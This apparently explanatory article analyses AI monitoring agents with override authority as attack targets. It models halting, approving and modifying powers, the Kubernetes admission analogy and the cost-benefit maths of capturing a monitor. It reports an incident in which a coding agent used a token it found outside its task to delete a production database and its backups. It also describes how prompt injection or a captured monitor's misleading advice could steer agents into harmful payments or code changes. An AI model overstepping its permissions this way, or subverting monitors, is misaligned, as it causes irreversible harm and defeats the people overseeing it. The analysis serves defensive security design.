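# AI Monitoring Agents With Override Authority as Attack Targets

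## Monitoring agents and how they came to hold authority

A monitoring agent is an AI system that reviews what other AI systems do. Companies mostly use monitoring agents to review coding assistants and office automation software, which can run commands, edit files and send data without a person typing each step. Some monitoring agents only watch and report, while others hold override authority, the power to halt, modify or approve another agent's actions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, gave a model the job of approving actions in their coding products, which users had done until then.

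### The working parts

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI agent as a generative AI model combined with software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. For example, a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests is an agent. A supervised agent is one whose actions another AI system reviews.

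A tool call is a request by the agent to use one of its tools, for instance to delete a file of old prices. A permission is a rule about which tool calls may go ahead. For example, the agent may be allowed to edit files only in the project folder. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that other systems accept as proof that its holder may use them.

An agent's credentials can let it do more, sometimes much more, than anyone meant to permit. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a car rental platform. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups. The token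 allowed this, although nobody had meant to give the agent that power.

The monitoring agent, or monitor, is the second AI system, which reads the proposed deletion and answers "allow" or "block". A separate component, the enforcement point, acts on that answer. It could be, for example, the program on a developer's computer that waits for approval before running each command. NIST's *Glossary* makes the same distinction for access control in general, between a "policy decision point" that determines whether to grant a request and a "policy enforcement point" that applies the decision.

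The last term, prompt injection, is the only one with no close counterpart in older software. It means hiding instructions in material that an AI reads in order to redirect the AI. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. He explains that this works because a language model draws no inherent distinction between instructions and data, since all of it is text from which the model predicts the next piece. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

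### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make a failing test pass, and the test needs a software library that is not installed. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it may read and edit certain files but, in this setup, may not access the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the model that reviews Codex's requests, describes the steps that follow.

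The agent proposes a tool call to download the library. The sandbox does not allow it, so the agent requests approval. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer model, with a compact record of the conversation and the agent's earlier tool calls. The reviewer returns a decision and a reason. If it approves, the download runs. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer path or else stop and ask the developer.

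The reviewer in this sequence produces a verdict but downloads nothing itself. The surrounding program acts on the verdict. The supervised agent's standing permissions don't change, which is why OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That description is accurate for the supervised agent but slightly understates the reviewer's authority, since the reviewer now makes a decision that a person used to make.

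*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI of how many decisions a reviewer makes. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer therefore judged only about 7% of the actions, but these were the ones that reached outside the sandbox, where an action can do the most damage.

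### Watching and intervening

Now suppose the same model received the record of the download an hour later and wrote a warning to the security team. It would be a monitor that only reports. Any damage would already have happened by then, but a wrong report would also do little by itself, because a person would still have to read it and decide what to do. When a monitor has override authority, its decision takes effect at once, whether it is right or wrong.

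The consultancy Gartner calls the whole product category "guardian agents", and Gartner (2025) sorts them into three types by what they are for:

- Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use.
- Monitors observe and track what agents do, and leave the follow-up to a human or to another AI.
- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions automatically, while the agents are running.

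Of Gartner's categories, only the protector clearly holds override authority. (Gartner uses "monitor" for a system that only watches, but the word's wider and more common sense includes protectors.) The categories are useful, but they sort products by purpose, while authority depends on how a product is connected to the system it checks. If a program automatically acts on a reviewer's verdict, that reviewer can block actions, whatever the vendor calls it. Codex's reviewer is an example.

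In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, Gartner expected guardian agents to progress from quality control to observation and finally to protection, when they would "detect and shut down rogue AI". Gartner's February 2026 market guide described deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) by Orchid Security, a company that sells identity software. Orchid adds that many standalone oversight platforms still lean toward observing, which is not enough for a customer who needs to stop a bad action before it happens.

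Coding tools adopted automated checks on actions faster. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. On August 14, Anthropic began making its own check, auto mode, the default for new sessions of its coding agent Claude Code on individual and team plans.

### Why approval moved from people to models

Before running a command, the agent used to show a prompt that the user could accept or reject. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

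OpenAI saw the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who turned on full access to avoid interruptions and users who approved commands they did not understand. They also report that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had settings that allowed any command beginning with "python", which in practice allows nearly everything. People who work around a permission system in these ways get less protection than its design suggests.

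Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, compares people who approve agents' actions to a nurse hearing alarms in an emergency room. The nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people approving agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

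The growing number of agents adds to this pressure. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant*, reports a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents in use by the end of 2028, against fewer than 15 in 2025. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, but even if the company had only a tenth as many agents and each asked for approval ten times a day, it would still face 150,000 prompts daily.

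Companies gave monitoring agents authority for commercial reasons as well as for safety. An agent that stops every few minutes for human approval cannot work through the night. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review on than under manual approval. Anthropic found that business users who adopted its automated check shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

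People are still involved in some decisions. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 still wanted human oversight for high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). The law requires a human signature in some cases, and an interviewee in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* gives audits as an example. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

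### The comparison of people and the automated check

Users could approve 97% of a coding agent's requests while still reading every one, because most of what it proposes is harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of what reaches it. Anthropic's finding that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents is a better hint of inattention, since it suggests they can push back when a question engages them. It is still only a hint, because a plan lends itself to editing more than a single command does. Measuring attention requires putting a dangerous command in front of people and counting how many notice.

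Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic compared the answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

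The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

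As the bottom row shows, the check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those, about one in twenty. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing, at least when people clicked through prompts in this way.

The testers got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

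These numbers may not hold outside the study, because the setting was artificial. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so they would have lost nothing if the database had been wiped. A developer with a real database to lose might read more closely. Other features of the design made the planted command easier to catch, since people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was not subtle.

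Each session also contained only one such command, so each tester supplied one observation. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares testers who met the command early with different testers who met it late, and doesn't show how any one person's attention changed over time. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, some of the decline comes from that difference between the groups. Finally, Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that performed better in it, and published the result in the article announcing that product as the default.

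False alarms matter too, since a check that refused everything would catch every harmful action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, so its catch rate did not come from refusing everything. But it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That sample is small, but the cases were mistakes agents had actually made. The article concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt with care.

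Data from ordinary use supports the experiment's result, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap in the experiment was large enough that a fairer design seems unlikely to reverse the result for the typical user, though whether it would for a careful user remains an open question.

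Nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the check, however. Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the check on. Those attacks had been tuned against an earlier Claude model acting as the agent, and they aimed to cause a harmful action, with the check as only one of the obstacles. The programmer and writer Willison (2026), who accepts that the check is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, wanted more independent confirmation of the result. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues examined the reviewer itself and found cases where it "could be misled into approving commands". David C's account of language models would predict this, since a monitor of this kind is also a language model and has to read something in order to judge.

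Official guidance has begun to recommend defending monitors. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train and test advanced agents, includes "Validate and Secure Monitors" among its ten practices. Gartner's market guide, as quoted in DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), tells buyers to "Guard the Guardians themselves". A captured monitor is one whose decisions an attacker controls, by whatever route. An inattentive person who clicks "approve" lets through whatever the agent happened to propose, whereas an attacker who controls the reviewer can choose what is approved.

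## The powers to halt, modify and approve

How much an attacker gains by capturing a monitor depends on what the surrounding program will do in response to the monitor's output. For example, an online shop might have three supervised agents. The support agent reads customer records and issues refunds of up to $200. The payments agent pays suppliers up to $50,000 per payment. The deployment agent changes the live website's code. Every action these agents take, including reading a customer record, passes through a single monitor for review.

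### Definitions

The permissions of agent i, written P_i, are the set of actions that the system will carry out for that agent once the monitor has given any approval they need. The support agent's P_i includes a $150 refund but not a $300 refund, which the system won't issue even if the monitor approves it.

Two subsets of P_i help separate the powers. R_i contains the actions that agent i proposes, and U_i contains the proposed actions that would run even without a monitor. So U_i ⊆ R_i ⊆ P_i.

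- **Halting** is stopping an action that would otherwise run. A captured halter can stop everything in U_i, or any part of it, but it can't add an action. If it stops nothing, the shop is as exposed as it would be with no monitor.
- **Approving** is letting an action run that would otherwise wait or fail. A captured approver can let through anything in R_i, which includes any harmful action within P_i that agent i proposes. If the agent proposes nothing harmful, there is nothing harmful to approve.
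- **Modifying** is replacing a proposed action with a different one, which the system then carries out with the agent's permissions. A captured modifier can bring about any action in the union P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ P_3. No agent has to cooperate. The modifier only needs an ordinary proposal to overwrite, and working agents produce those all day.

A monitor can hold more than one of these powers, and whoever captures it then gains all of them.

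A modifier has the reach of the full union only if it can substitute any action for any other, and many real modifiers can't. If the shop's monitor can change the details of a tool call but not the tool, it can turn a small refund into a $200 refund but can't turn it into a supplier payment. This restriction matters less than it seems when all three agents are active, because one of them will soon make a supplier payment that the monitor can alter. The union also understates the danger in one respect, because it limits each single action, but a series of actions can change the limits. For example, the code of the live website may well include the rule that caps refunds at $200, so a monitor that can change the code could raise the cap.

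An approval also has a scope. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two versions of an email agent that needs its user's approval before it sends a reply. In the first version, an approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. An instruction hidden in an incoming email can then use up the approval to send out the user's private data, and the approved reply is never sent. In the second version, the approval covers only the exact reply, so the agent can't send a different message. An attacker who can observe timing may still learn whether the private data matches the reply, but that is a far smaller leak. The shop's monitor should therefore approve "refund $40 on order 1182" rather than "one refund", which would let the agent, or whoever has misled it, choose the amount.

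### The worst outcomes in the shop

| | Captured halter | Captured approver | Captured modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customers get no refunds or answers | $200 refunds go to fraudsters, if the agent proposes them | A lookup of one customer becomes a lookup of every customer |
| Payments agent | Suppliers go unpaid | The shop pays a forged $48,000 invoice, if the agent proposes it | A $300 payment becomes a $50,000 payment |
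| Deployment agent | A security fix never goes live | A harmful code change goes live, if the agent proposes it | A spelling correction becomes code that copies card numbers |

A compromised monitor that halts everything does obvious damage, and the shop's owner would probably notice within the hour. Selective halting is harder to spot, because a monitor that blocks one security fix and gives a plausible reason looks like it is just being cautious.

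Every entry in the approver's column includes the condition "if the agent proposes it." To benefit from capturing the approver, an attacker must therefore also mislead one of the agents or wait for one to make a mistake. Such mistakes do happen, as when the coding agent at PocketOS proposed deleting the production database without any attacker involved. But an attacker who waits can't choose the time or the target.

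The modifier's column has no such condition. If the payments agent makes ten payments a day, a captured modifier can raise each of them to the maximum, for a total of $500,000 a day until someone notices. Where the money can go depends on P_i. Limits that the bank enforces still hold after the monitor is captured, so if the bank will pay only suppliers that the shop has registered, a payment to the attacker's own account lies outside P_i and the monitor can't bring it about. The attacker could only overpay real suppliers, which hurts the shop but earns the attacker little.

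### What the defender gets for the extra power

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) ranks four kinds of monitor by these powers. It models a monitor as a machine that receives a program's actions one at a time and outputs the actions that take effect. A truncation automaton can only stop the program for good. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own. An edit automaton can drop and insert actions, so it can replace one action with another. The shop's modifier is an edit automaton, and its halter is a truncation or suppression automaton.

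They then asked which rules each kind can enforce, and the answer depends on how much the monitor may interfere with a program that behaves well. Suppose the monitor must pass on each valid action before it looks at the next one, and the program may attempt any actions in any order. Then all four kinds can enforce exactly the same rules, so the power to insert and replace actions adds nothing. These are the rules for which nothing later can put a violation right, such as "Never pay more than $50,000".

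AI agents mostly work under the first condition, because an agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next. For rules about forbidden actions, then, giving the monitor the power to rewrite increases the harm from capture without increasing the number of rules it can enforce. This is a strong argument against modifiers, but it is not conclusive, because the theorem doesn't measure how useful the program remains. A monitor that removes a customer's address from an outgoing report and lets the rest through may be more useful to the shop than one that blocks the report.

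The result also changes when the monitor may hold actions back. An edit automaton can then enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished sequence of actions. It withholds actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them. Ligatti and colleagues note that if the monitored program corrupts the monitor, the monitor can no longer enforce "any meaningful properties". They also point out that a monitor may be unable to insert an action that requires a password or secret key it doesn't have. This restricts an honest monitor, but it also limits the damage a captured one can do. If each supplier payment needs a signature that only the payments agent can produce, and the signature covers the amount and the payee, the monitor can't change either without invalidating the signature.

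### Validating and mutating controllers in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across a group of computers (a cluster), has a counterpart to these powers. Every request to change the cluster goes to a component called the API server. Before saving the change, the API server runs pieces of code called admission controllers to check the request. There are two kinds, validating and mutating, and only mutating controllers may alter the data in the request. Some controllers pass the request to a webhook, a separate program that the API server calls over the network.

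Suppose the shop's deployment agent asks the cluster to run two copies of the checkout program. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a validating webhook must return at least the request's identifier and "true" or "false" for whether to allow it. The webhook may also include a message explaining a refusal. A mutating webhook can return "true" with a patch, which is a list of edits to the request. One example patch in the documentation sets the number of copies to three. If a webhook returned that patch for the shop's request, the API server would apply it, and the agent would get three copies instead of two.

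A validating webhook can halt a request but cannot approve one on its own, even though it answers "true" to allow it. The API server checks the requester's identity and permissions before it consults any admission controller, and a rejection from any one controller defeats the request. A captured validating webhook that answers "true" can therefore let through only requests that could have gone ahead without it.

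Elastic's *Kubernetes Admission Webhook Created or Modified*, a security company's documentation for a rule that detects suspicious webhooks, describes how attackers can use them. An attacker can block the installation of security tools with a hostile validating webhook, or add a malicious program to every new workload in the cluster with a hostile mutating webhook. SUSE's *Threat Model* lists a related danger, in which an attacker gets a mutating controller to change a workload so that it can create a container with special privileges. The controller may be working as designed in that case, but applying a badly written rule.

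Kubernetes runs mutating controllers before validating ones. A webhook that has to check the final version of a request should therefore be a validating one, since another webhook may change the request after a mutating webhook has processed it. The order also limits the damage a captured mutating controller can do, because its edits still have to pass every validating controller. That protection depends on the validators' rules, and it is lost if the same attacker controls the validators too.

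Admission controllers check requests to create, change or delete data, and a few special operations such as opening a connection, but not requests to read data. A monitor built the same way could stop a refund but couldn't stop the shop's support agent from reading every customer record. A captured monitor can stop all of an agent's actions only if they all pass through it.

Claude Code offers similar controls for an AI agent. A company can attach a hook, a check that runs before each tool call and may be a language model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the hook can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, defer the decision or rewrite the call's input. If several hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence. Rewriting creates the same ordering problem as in Kubernetes. In auto mode, Anthropic's server reviews the input that Claude wrote, so Claude Code can deny a call whose input a hook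 has changed. Claude may then issue the changed call itself for the server to review. If Claude repeats the new input exactly in its next response, Claude Code ignores any further rewriting by the hook, so the call runs with the input the server reviewed.

### SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research design for a monitor with a wider range of responses. The monitor is built on language models and watches groups of agents that work together. It draws a graph in which the agents and tools are points and the messages and tool calls are arrows between them, then looks for suspicious points, arrows and paths. It can enforce a policy through "alerts, rewrites, or collaborative negotiation with misbehaving agents", so on that description it is a modifier.

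SentinelAgent's two case studies mainly show detection and alerts. The first used an email assistant made of three agents. One attack email led it to forward a fraudulent notice, and another led it to reveal the user's calendar. SentinelAgent flagged both attacks and raised alerts. The second used Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A request to process a file led the agents to run code that sent private data to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the chain of events and isolated the affected path, which is closer to halting. The case studies do little to test its stated ability to rewrite.

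SentinelAgent's data collection also suits alerting better than intervention. It receives records of the agents' actions in near real time, through queues designed not to slow the agents down. For SentinelAgent to stop or rewrite an action in the shop, the owner would have to make the agents wait for its response before acting.

He and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the monitor, which they treat as a trusted component with privileged access to records and system state. This assumption is common in security research and lets them study attacks on the agents in isolation, but it is in tension with their acknowledgement that the monitor runs on a language model and may be susceptible to adversarial inputs. They also warn that a compromised orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, could cause huge damage, and suggest that designers restrict its access. The same argument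 applies to a monitor that can rewrite the actions of every agent, including the orchestrator.

### Powers that resemble override

**Alerting** leaves the decision to someone else. A captured monitor that can only alert may fail to report a forged invoice, or raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them. It can also expose the data it reviews. Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* (2022) warns that admission controllers have access to sensitive information such as credentials, and recommends restricting their connections to outside networks. It also notes that an attack on a webhook has a larger impact when several clusters share it. The shop's monitor sees customer records, so a thief may want to capture it even if it can't stop refunds.

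**Writing the policy** decides future cases. An approval lets one payment through, while a new rule exempting payments under $50,000 from review lets through every later payment below that amount. The two are easy to confuse because one answer can do both. In Claude Code, a hook that answers a permission request can also return a change to the permission rules, and some of these changes are saved to a settings file and outlast the session. An owner who regains control of a captured monitor stops its approvals but still has to find the rules it added.

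**Revoking credentials** makes P_i smaller, whereas a denial leaves it unchanged and the agent can try again. Dongol studies monitors that withdraw a tool from an agent as soon as it reads untrusted content. He proves that if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call, such instructions can't leak anything that the agent's task wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes, among other things, that each hidden instruction triggers a single call. The drawback is that an agent that needs to send a reply after reading an email can't do so. For an attacker, revocation works like halting, except that the damage lasts until someone restores access. The damage may also spread to other programs that depend on the same credential.

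**Restarting an agent** halts it and then starts it afresh. He et al. mention resets as a remedy for a misbehaving agent, alongside restrictions on what it can do. A restarted agent that loses its memory of the last few minutes may repeat what it did in that time. If the payments agent had paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment, it might pay again. Unlike the power to halt, the power to restart can therefore cause actions to run.

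### Hard cases

Monitors often explain a refusal, and the agent often acts on the explanation. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests the safety of agents that operate a computer, the agent receives the monitor's feedback and proposes a revised action. This is formally a halt, since the agent writes the new proposal. But a captured monitor could refuse a $300 payment and tell the agent that the supplier's account number has changed. If the agent believes this, it will propose paying the account the attacker chose, and the monitor will approve the payment.

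The power to deny with advice therefore falls between the powers to approve and to modify. With it, the attacker can reach any action in P_i that agent i can be persuaded to propose. That might be anywhere from very few actions to nearly all of P_i, depending on how readily the agent follows advice.

A second check doesn't protect against a compromised monitor if the same monitor performs it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent may revise a flagged action, and the same monitor checks the revision. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a design in which one assessment supplies both the advice to the agent and the basis for letting the action run. Whoever controls that assessment controls both the advice and the test of whether the agent followed it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the system limits retries,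 then permanently blocks the call and sends the full history to a human. The limit helps when an agent is stuck in a loop, but it helps less when the monitor is compromised, because the monitor would approve the attacker's chosen action before the retries ran out.

There is little evidence on how readily agents follow advice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared bare denials with denials that included feedback, across five models. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions in which the agent met the missing requirement and successfully reissued the call rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The feedback therefore changed what agents did, although most denied actions still ended without a recovery. All of this feedback was honest, and some of the requirements may have been impossible to meet, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would follow bad advice. Even a low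 rate could be enough for an attacker who controls a monitor that reviews thousands of actions.

Whether rewriting a message counts as modifying depends on who receives it. If the support agent writes to a customer and the monitor changes the text, the harm is done as soon as the message goes out under the shop's name. This is full modification, because sending a message is an action in the support agent's P_i. If the message goes to the payments agent instead, no money moves until that agent proposes an action. The monitor has then influenced the payments agent much as it would by giving advice, except that the advice appears to come from the support agent.

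Removing a message is milder but can have a similar effect. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes among its defences a monitor that scores each message and tool call for suspiciousness. The monitor blocks tool calls that score above a threshold and removes messages above it from the conversation. If it removes the support agent's message "do not pay this invoice, the customer says it is forged", the payments agent may make a payment that the message would have prevented, even though the monitor added no action of its own.

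Claude Code also has a hook that changes only the text shown to the user. The agent's own record keeps the original, so the hook has no direct power over the agent, but it can lead the user to agree to something based on a description the agent never wrote.

**A halt in the middle of a transaction.** Suppose the deployment agent has to switch off the shop's fraud check, update the payment code, and switch the fraud check back on. A captured monitor that can only halt agents can wait for the first step and then stop the agent. The agent had a good reason for every step that ran, but the shop now has no fraud check, which neither the agent nor its owner intended. The monitor can't add actions, but it can produce a state that the agents would never have left in place on their own.

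An uncompromised monitor that can only halt a program can cause the same damage by accident. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that acquires a resource, uses it and must then release it. If the release is missing, such a monitor cannot add it. They also model a market in which a customer takes apples and pays for them. Their edit automaton holds back the first half of the exchange until the second half arrives, then lets both through. This prevents half-finished transactions, but it requires a monitor that can hold back actions and insert them later, which is the power that makes capture most dangerous.

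The shop can get the same benefit more safely if the deployment system, rather than the monitor, groups the three steps. The system could accept them only as a single unit that runs completely or not at all. The monitor would then approve or reject one proposal, and a captured monitor could use its halt power to delay the update, but not to leave the fraud check switched off. This doesn't work for sequences with steps that can't be undone, such as a bank transfer or an email to a customer. In those, the agent should take the step that is dangerous to leave unfinished as late as possible.

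## Why concentrated authority attracts attackers

A thief who wants money from the online shop can try to mislead the payments agent, or can go after the monitor that reviews all three agents. Four premises together suggest that the monitor is the better target:

1. Its authority reaches many agents.
2. It has to read material that attackers can influence.
3. People and other programs rarely recheck its decisions.
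4. Capturing it costs less than capturing every agent it supervises.

CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020) makes a similar argument about older software. It says administrators commonly gave SolarWinds Orion, a network monitoring product, "pervasive privileges, making it a valuable target". People who oversee an AI system need far-reaching privileges, so their logins can be high-priority targets too, as Ditz, Lazar and colleagues point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025).

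### How far the authority reaches

The first premise looks doubtful for a per-action classifier, a model that judges one proposed action and retains nothing afterwards. It may hold no credentials, in which case an attacker who takes it over can't use it to log in anywhere. An attacker who fools it with a cleverly worded invoice affects only one verdict, because the next action goes to a fresh copy that has no record of the invoice.

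Having no credentials makes the classifier less valuable to a thief, but its verdicts still matter because the enforcement point carries out approved actions with the agents' permissions. How much an attacker gains from one success depends on what they control. A misleading invoice changes one verdict, although the same wording may work again because every copy of the model has the same weaknesses. An attacker who controls the model's instructions, or the server that relays its verdicts, controls every verdict until someone notices. The premise therefore holds fully for an attacker who controls the server, but only partly for one who has found a misleading sentence.

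### Material from outside

The shop's monitor may need to see the invoice to judge whether a payment is legitimate, but anyone can send the shop an invoice. A designer could show the monitor only the amount, the payee and the account number. That removes most of the attacker's words but also the evidence the monitor needs, because a genuine payment to a supplier's new account and a forged one can look identical in those three fields.

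Withholding text works best for actions that a simple rule could judge anyway. It works badly for the deployment agent because the monitor has to review the code that agent proposes, and some of that code may come from outside.

The argument can hold without this premise, though. In the attacks on SolarWinds, Kaseya and Trivy described below, the attackers altered the software or exploited a flaw in it, which required no persuasion. A monitor that runs on a language model can fail in those ways too, and attackers can also try to persuade it.

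### Rechecking

Automating approvals would save very little if someone reread every one. The shop still has other checks. An auditor can sample the monitor's decisions, the bank applies its own limits, and an accountant compares payments with orders at the end of each month.

These checks shorten how long an attacker can use a captured monitor, but most of them happen after the money is gone. A captured modifier can cost the shop up to $500,000 a day, so an audit at the end of a five-day week would find losses of up to $2.5 million.

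Random sampling is more likely to catch attackers who alter many payments than those who alter only a few. If the auditor rechecks a random 1% of payments, an attacker who alters 100 of them has a 63% chance of having at least one rechecked, compared with 1% for an attacker who alters a single large payment. The auditor also needs records that the monitor didn't write, since a compromised monitor can give a plausible reason for each approval.

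### What capture costs

The fourth premise can be made more exact by comparing what an attacker gets for each dollar spent. Suppose an attempt on one agent costs k, succeeds with probability p and earns G. An honest monitor catches a fraction c of the successes, so the expected return per dollar is p(1−c)G/k. An attempt on the monitor costs K and succeeds with probability q. If the monitor can modify actions, success earns G from each of n agents, and the expected return per dollar is qnG/K. The monitor is the better target when

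K/k < nq / (p(1−c))

With 100 agents, p = 5%, c = 90% and q = 1%, the right-hand side is 200, so the attacker should prefer the monitor unless an attempt on it costs at least 200 times as much as an attempt on an agent. For the shop's three agents, the figure is 6. It grows with the number of agents and as the monitor catches more attacks. If the monitor caught nothing, the figure for 100 agents would be 20. An effective monitor stops most direct attacks on the agents, which makes the monitor itself a more attractive target by comparison.

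This calculation assumes that attacking 100 agents takes 100 times as much effort as attacking one. That assumption is much weaker if all the agents run on the same language model, because an attacker who finds wording that misleads one can try it on the rest with little extra effort. However, each reused attempt still has to get past a monitor that hasn't been compromised.

If the monitor can only approve actions, the attacker may need to compromise an agent as well. With the same figures, capturing this kind of monitor adds less than a twentieth as much to the attacker's expected earnings as capturing one that can modify actions, because the attacker still has to mislead the agents one by one. A thief who wants a single forged payment may find it easier to mislead the payments agent and hope that the monitor misses the payment.

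Concentrating authority can also help defenders, because one monitor is easier to protect thoroughly than 100 agents. A company could assign its best engineers to the monitor and make it very hard to capture. This is the best argument for concentrating authority, and whether it succeeds depends on how much harder those defenses make an attack.

### When a monitor lowers the expected loss

Suppose that attackers breach each of n agents with probability p over a year, and that each breach costs the company L. Without a monitor, the expected loss is npL. An honest monitor catches a fraction c of the breaches before they do harm, which leaves np(1−c)L. With probability q, an attacker captures the monitor. If it can modify actions, the attacker can then cause the loss L at every agent, or nL in total. The expected loss with the monitor is

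(1−q)np(1−c)L + qnL

The monitor helps if this is less than npL. Dividing both sides by nL and solving for q gives

q < pc / (1−p(1−c))

With p = 0.05 and c = 0.9, the limit is 0.045/0.995, or about 4.5%.

For example, a company with 100 agents that loses $10,000 per breach might expect to lose $50,000 a year without a monitor, and $5,000 with a monitor that nobody can capture. If the chance of capture is 1%, the expected loss is $14,950, and $10,000 of that comes from capture. Halving the chance of capture would then save about twice as much as halving the breaches the monitor misses. If the chance of capture is 10%, the expected loss is $104,500, more than double the loss with no monitor.

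The limit on q changes with p and c as follows:

| Chance of breaching one agent (p) | Monitor catches 50% | Monitor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

The limit on the monitor's chance of capture is always below p, the chance that a single agent is breached, unless the monitor catches every breach. A monitor that can modify actions must therefore be harder to capture than a single agent is to breach. This requirement gets stricter as the agents get safer. For example, a monitor with a 3% chance of capture is worth having when p is 5%, but does more harm than good when p is 1%.

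#### Why the number of agents cancels

Both expected losses are proportional to n, so n cancels when we compare them. A company with 10,000 agents has the same limit on q as a company with ten.

The risk of losing everything at once doesn't cancel. If attackers breach each of 100 agents independently with probability 5%, the chance that they breach even 20 of them is less than one in a million. With a modifier that attackers capture 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance of losing all 100. The average loss is much lower with this monitor, but the worst case is far more likely. A company that could survive a few breaches a year but not a hundred on one day might reasonably refuse the monitor. (Breaches of agents that share a model aren't really independent, so the contrast is somewhat smaller in practice.)

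The actual q probably also rises as n grows, because capturing the monitor of 10,000 agents earns an attacker far more than capturing the monitor of ten, which justifies more attempts and more expensive ones. The limit on q stays the same, so a monitor that was worth having for a small company may need much better protection as the company adds agents.

q is hard to estimate for any real monitor. The 720 failed prompt injection attempts in the test Anthropic commissioned can't be used to estimate it, because they weren't attempts to take control of the check, for instance through its supplier or settings.

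#### Monitors with less power

A veto-only monitor can refuse actions but can't change or start them, so if an attacker captures it, the loss from breaches is npL, the same as with no monitor. The expected loss is npL(1−c(1−q)), which is never more than npL. In the example with 100 agents and a 10% chance of capture, the expected loss is $9,500, compared with $104,500 for a monitor that can modify actions. The formula leaves out the potentially serious harm from refusing good actions, such as a security fix.

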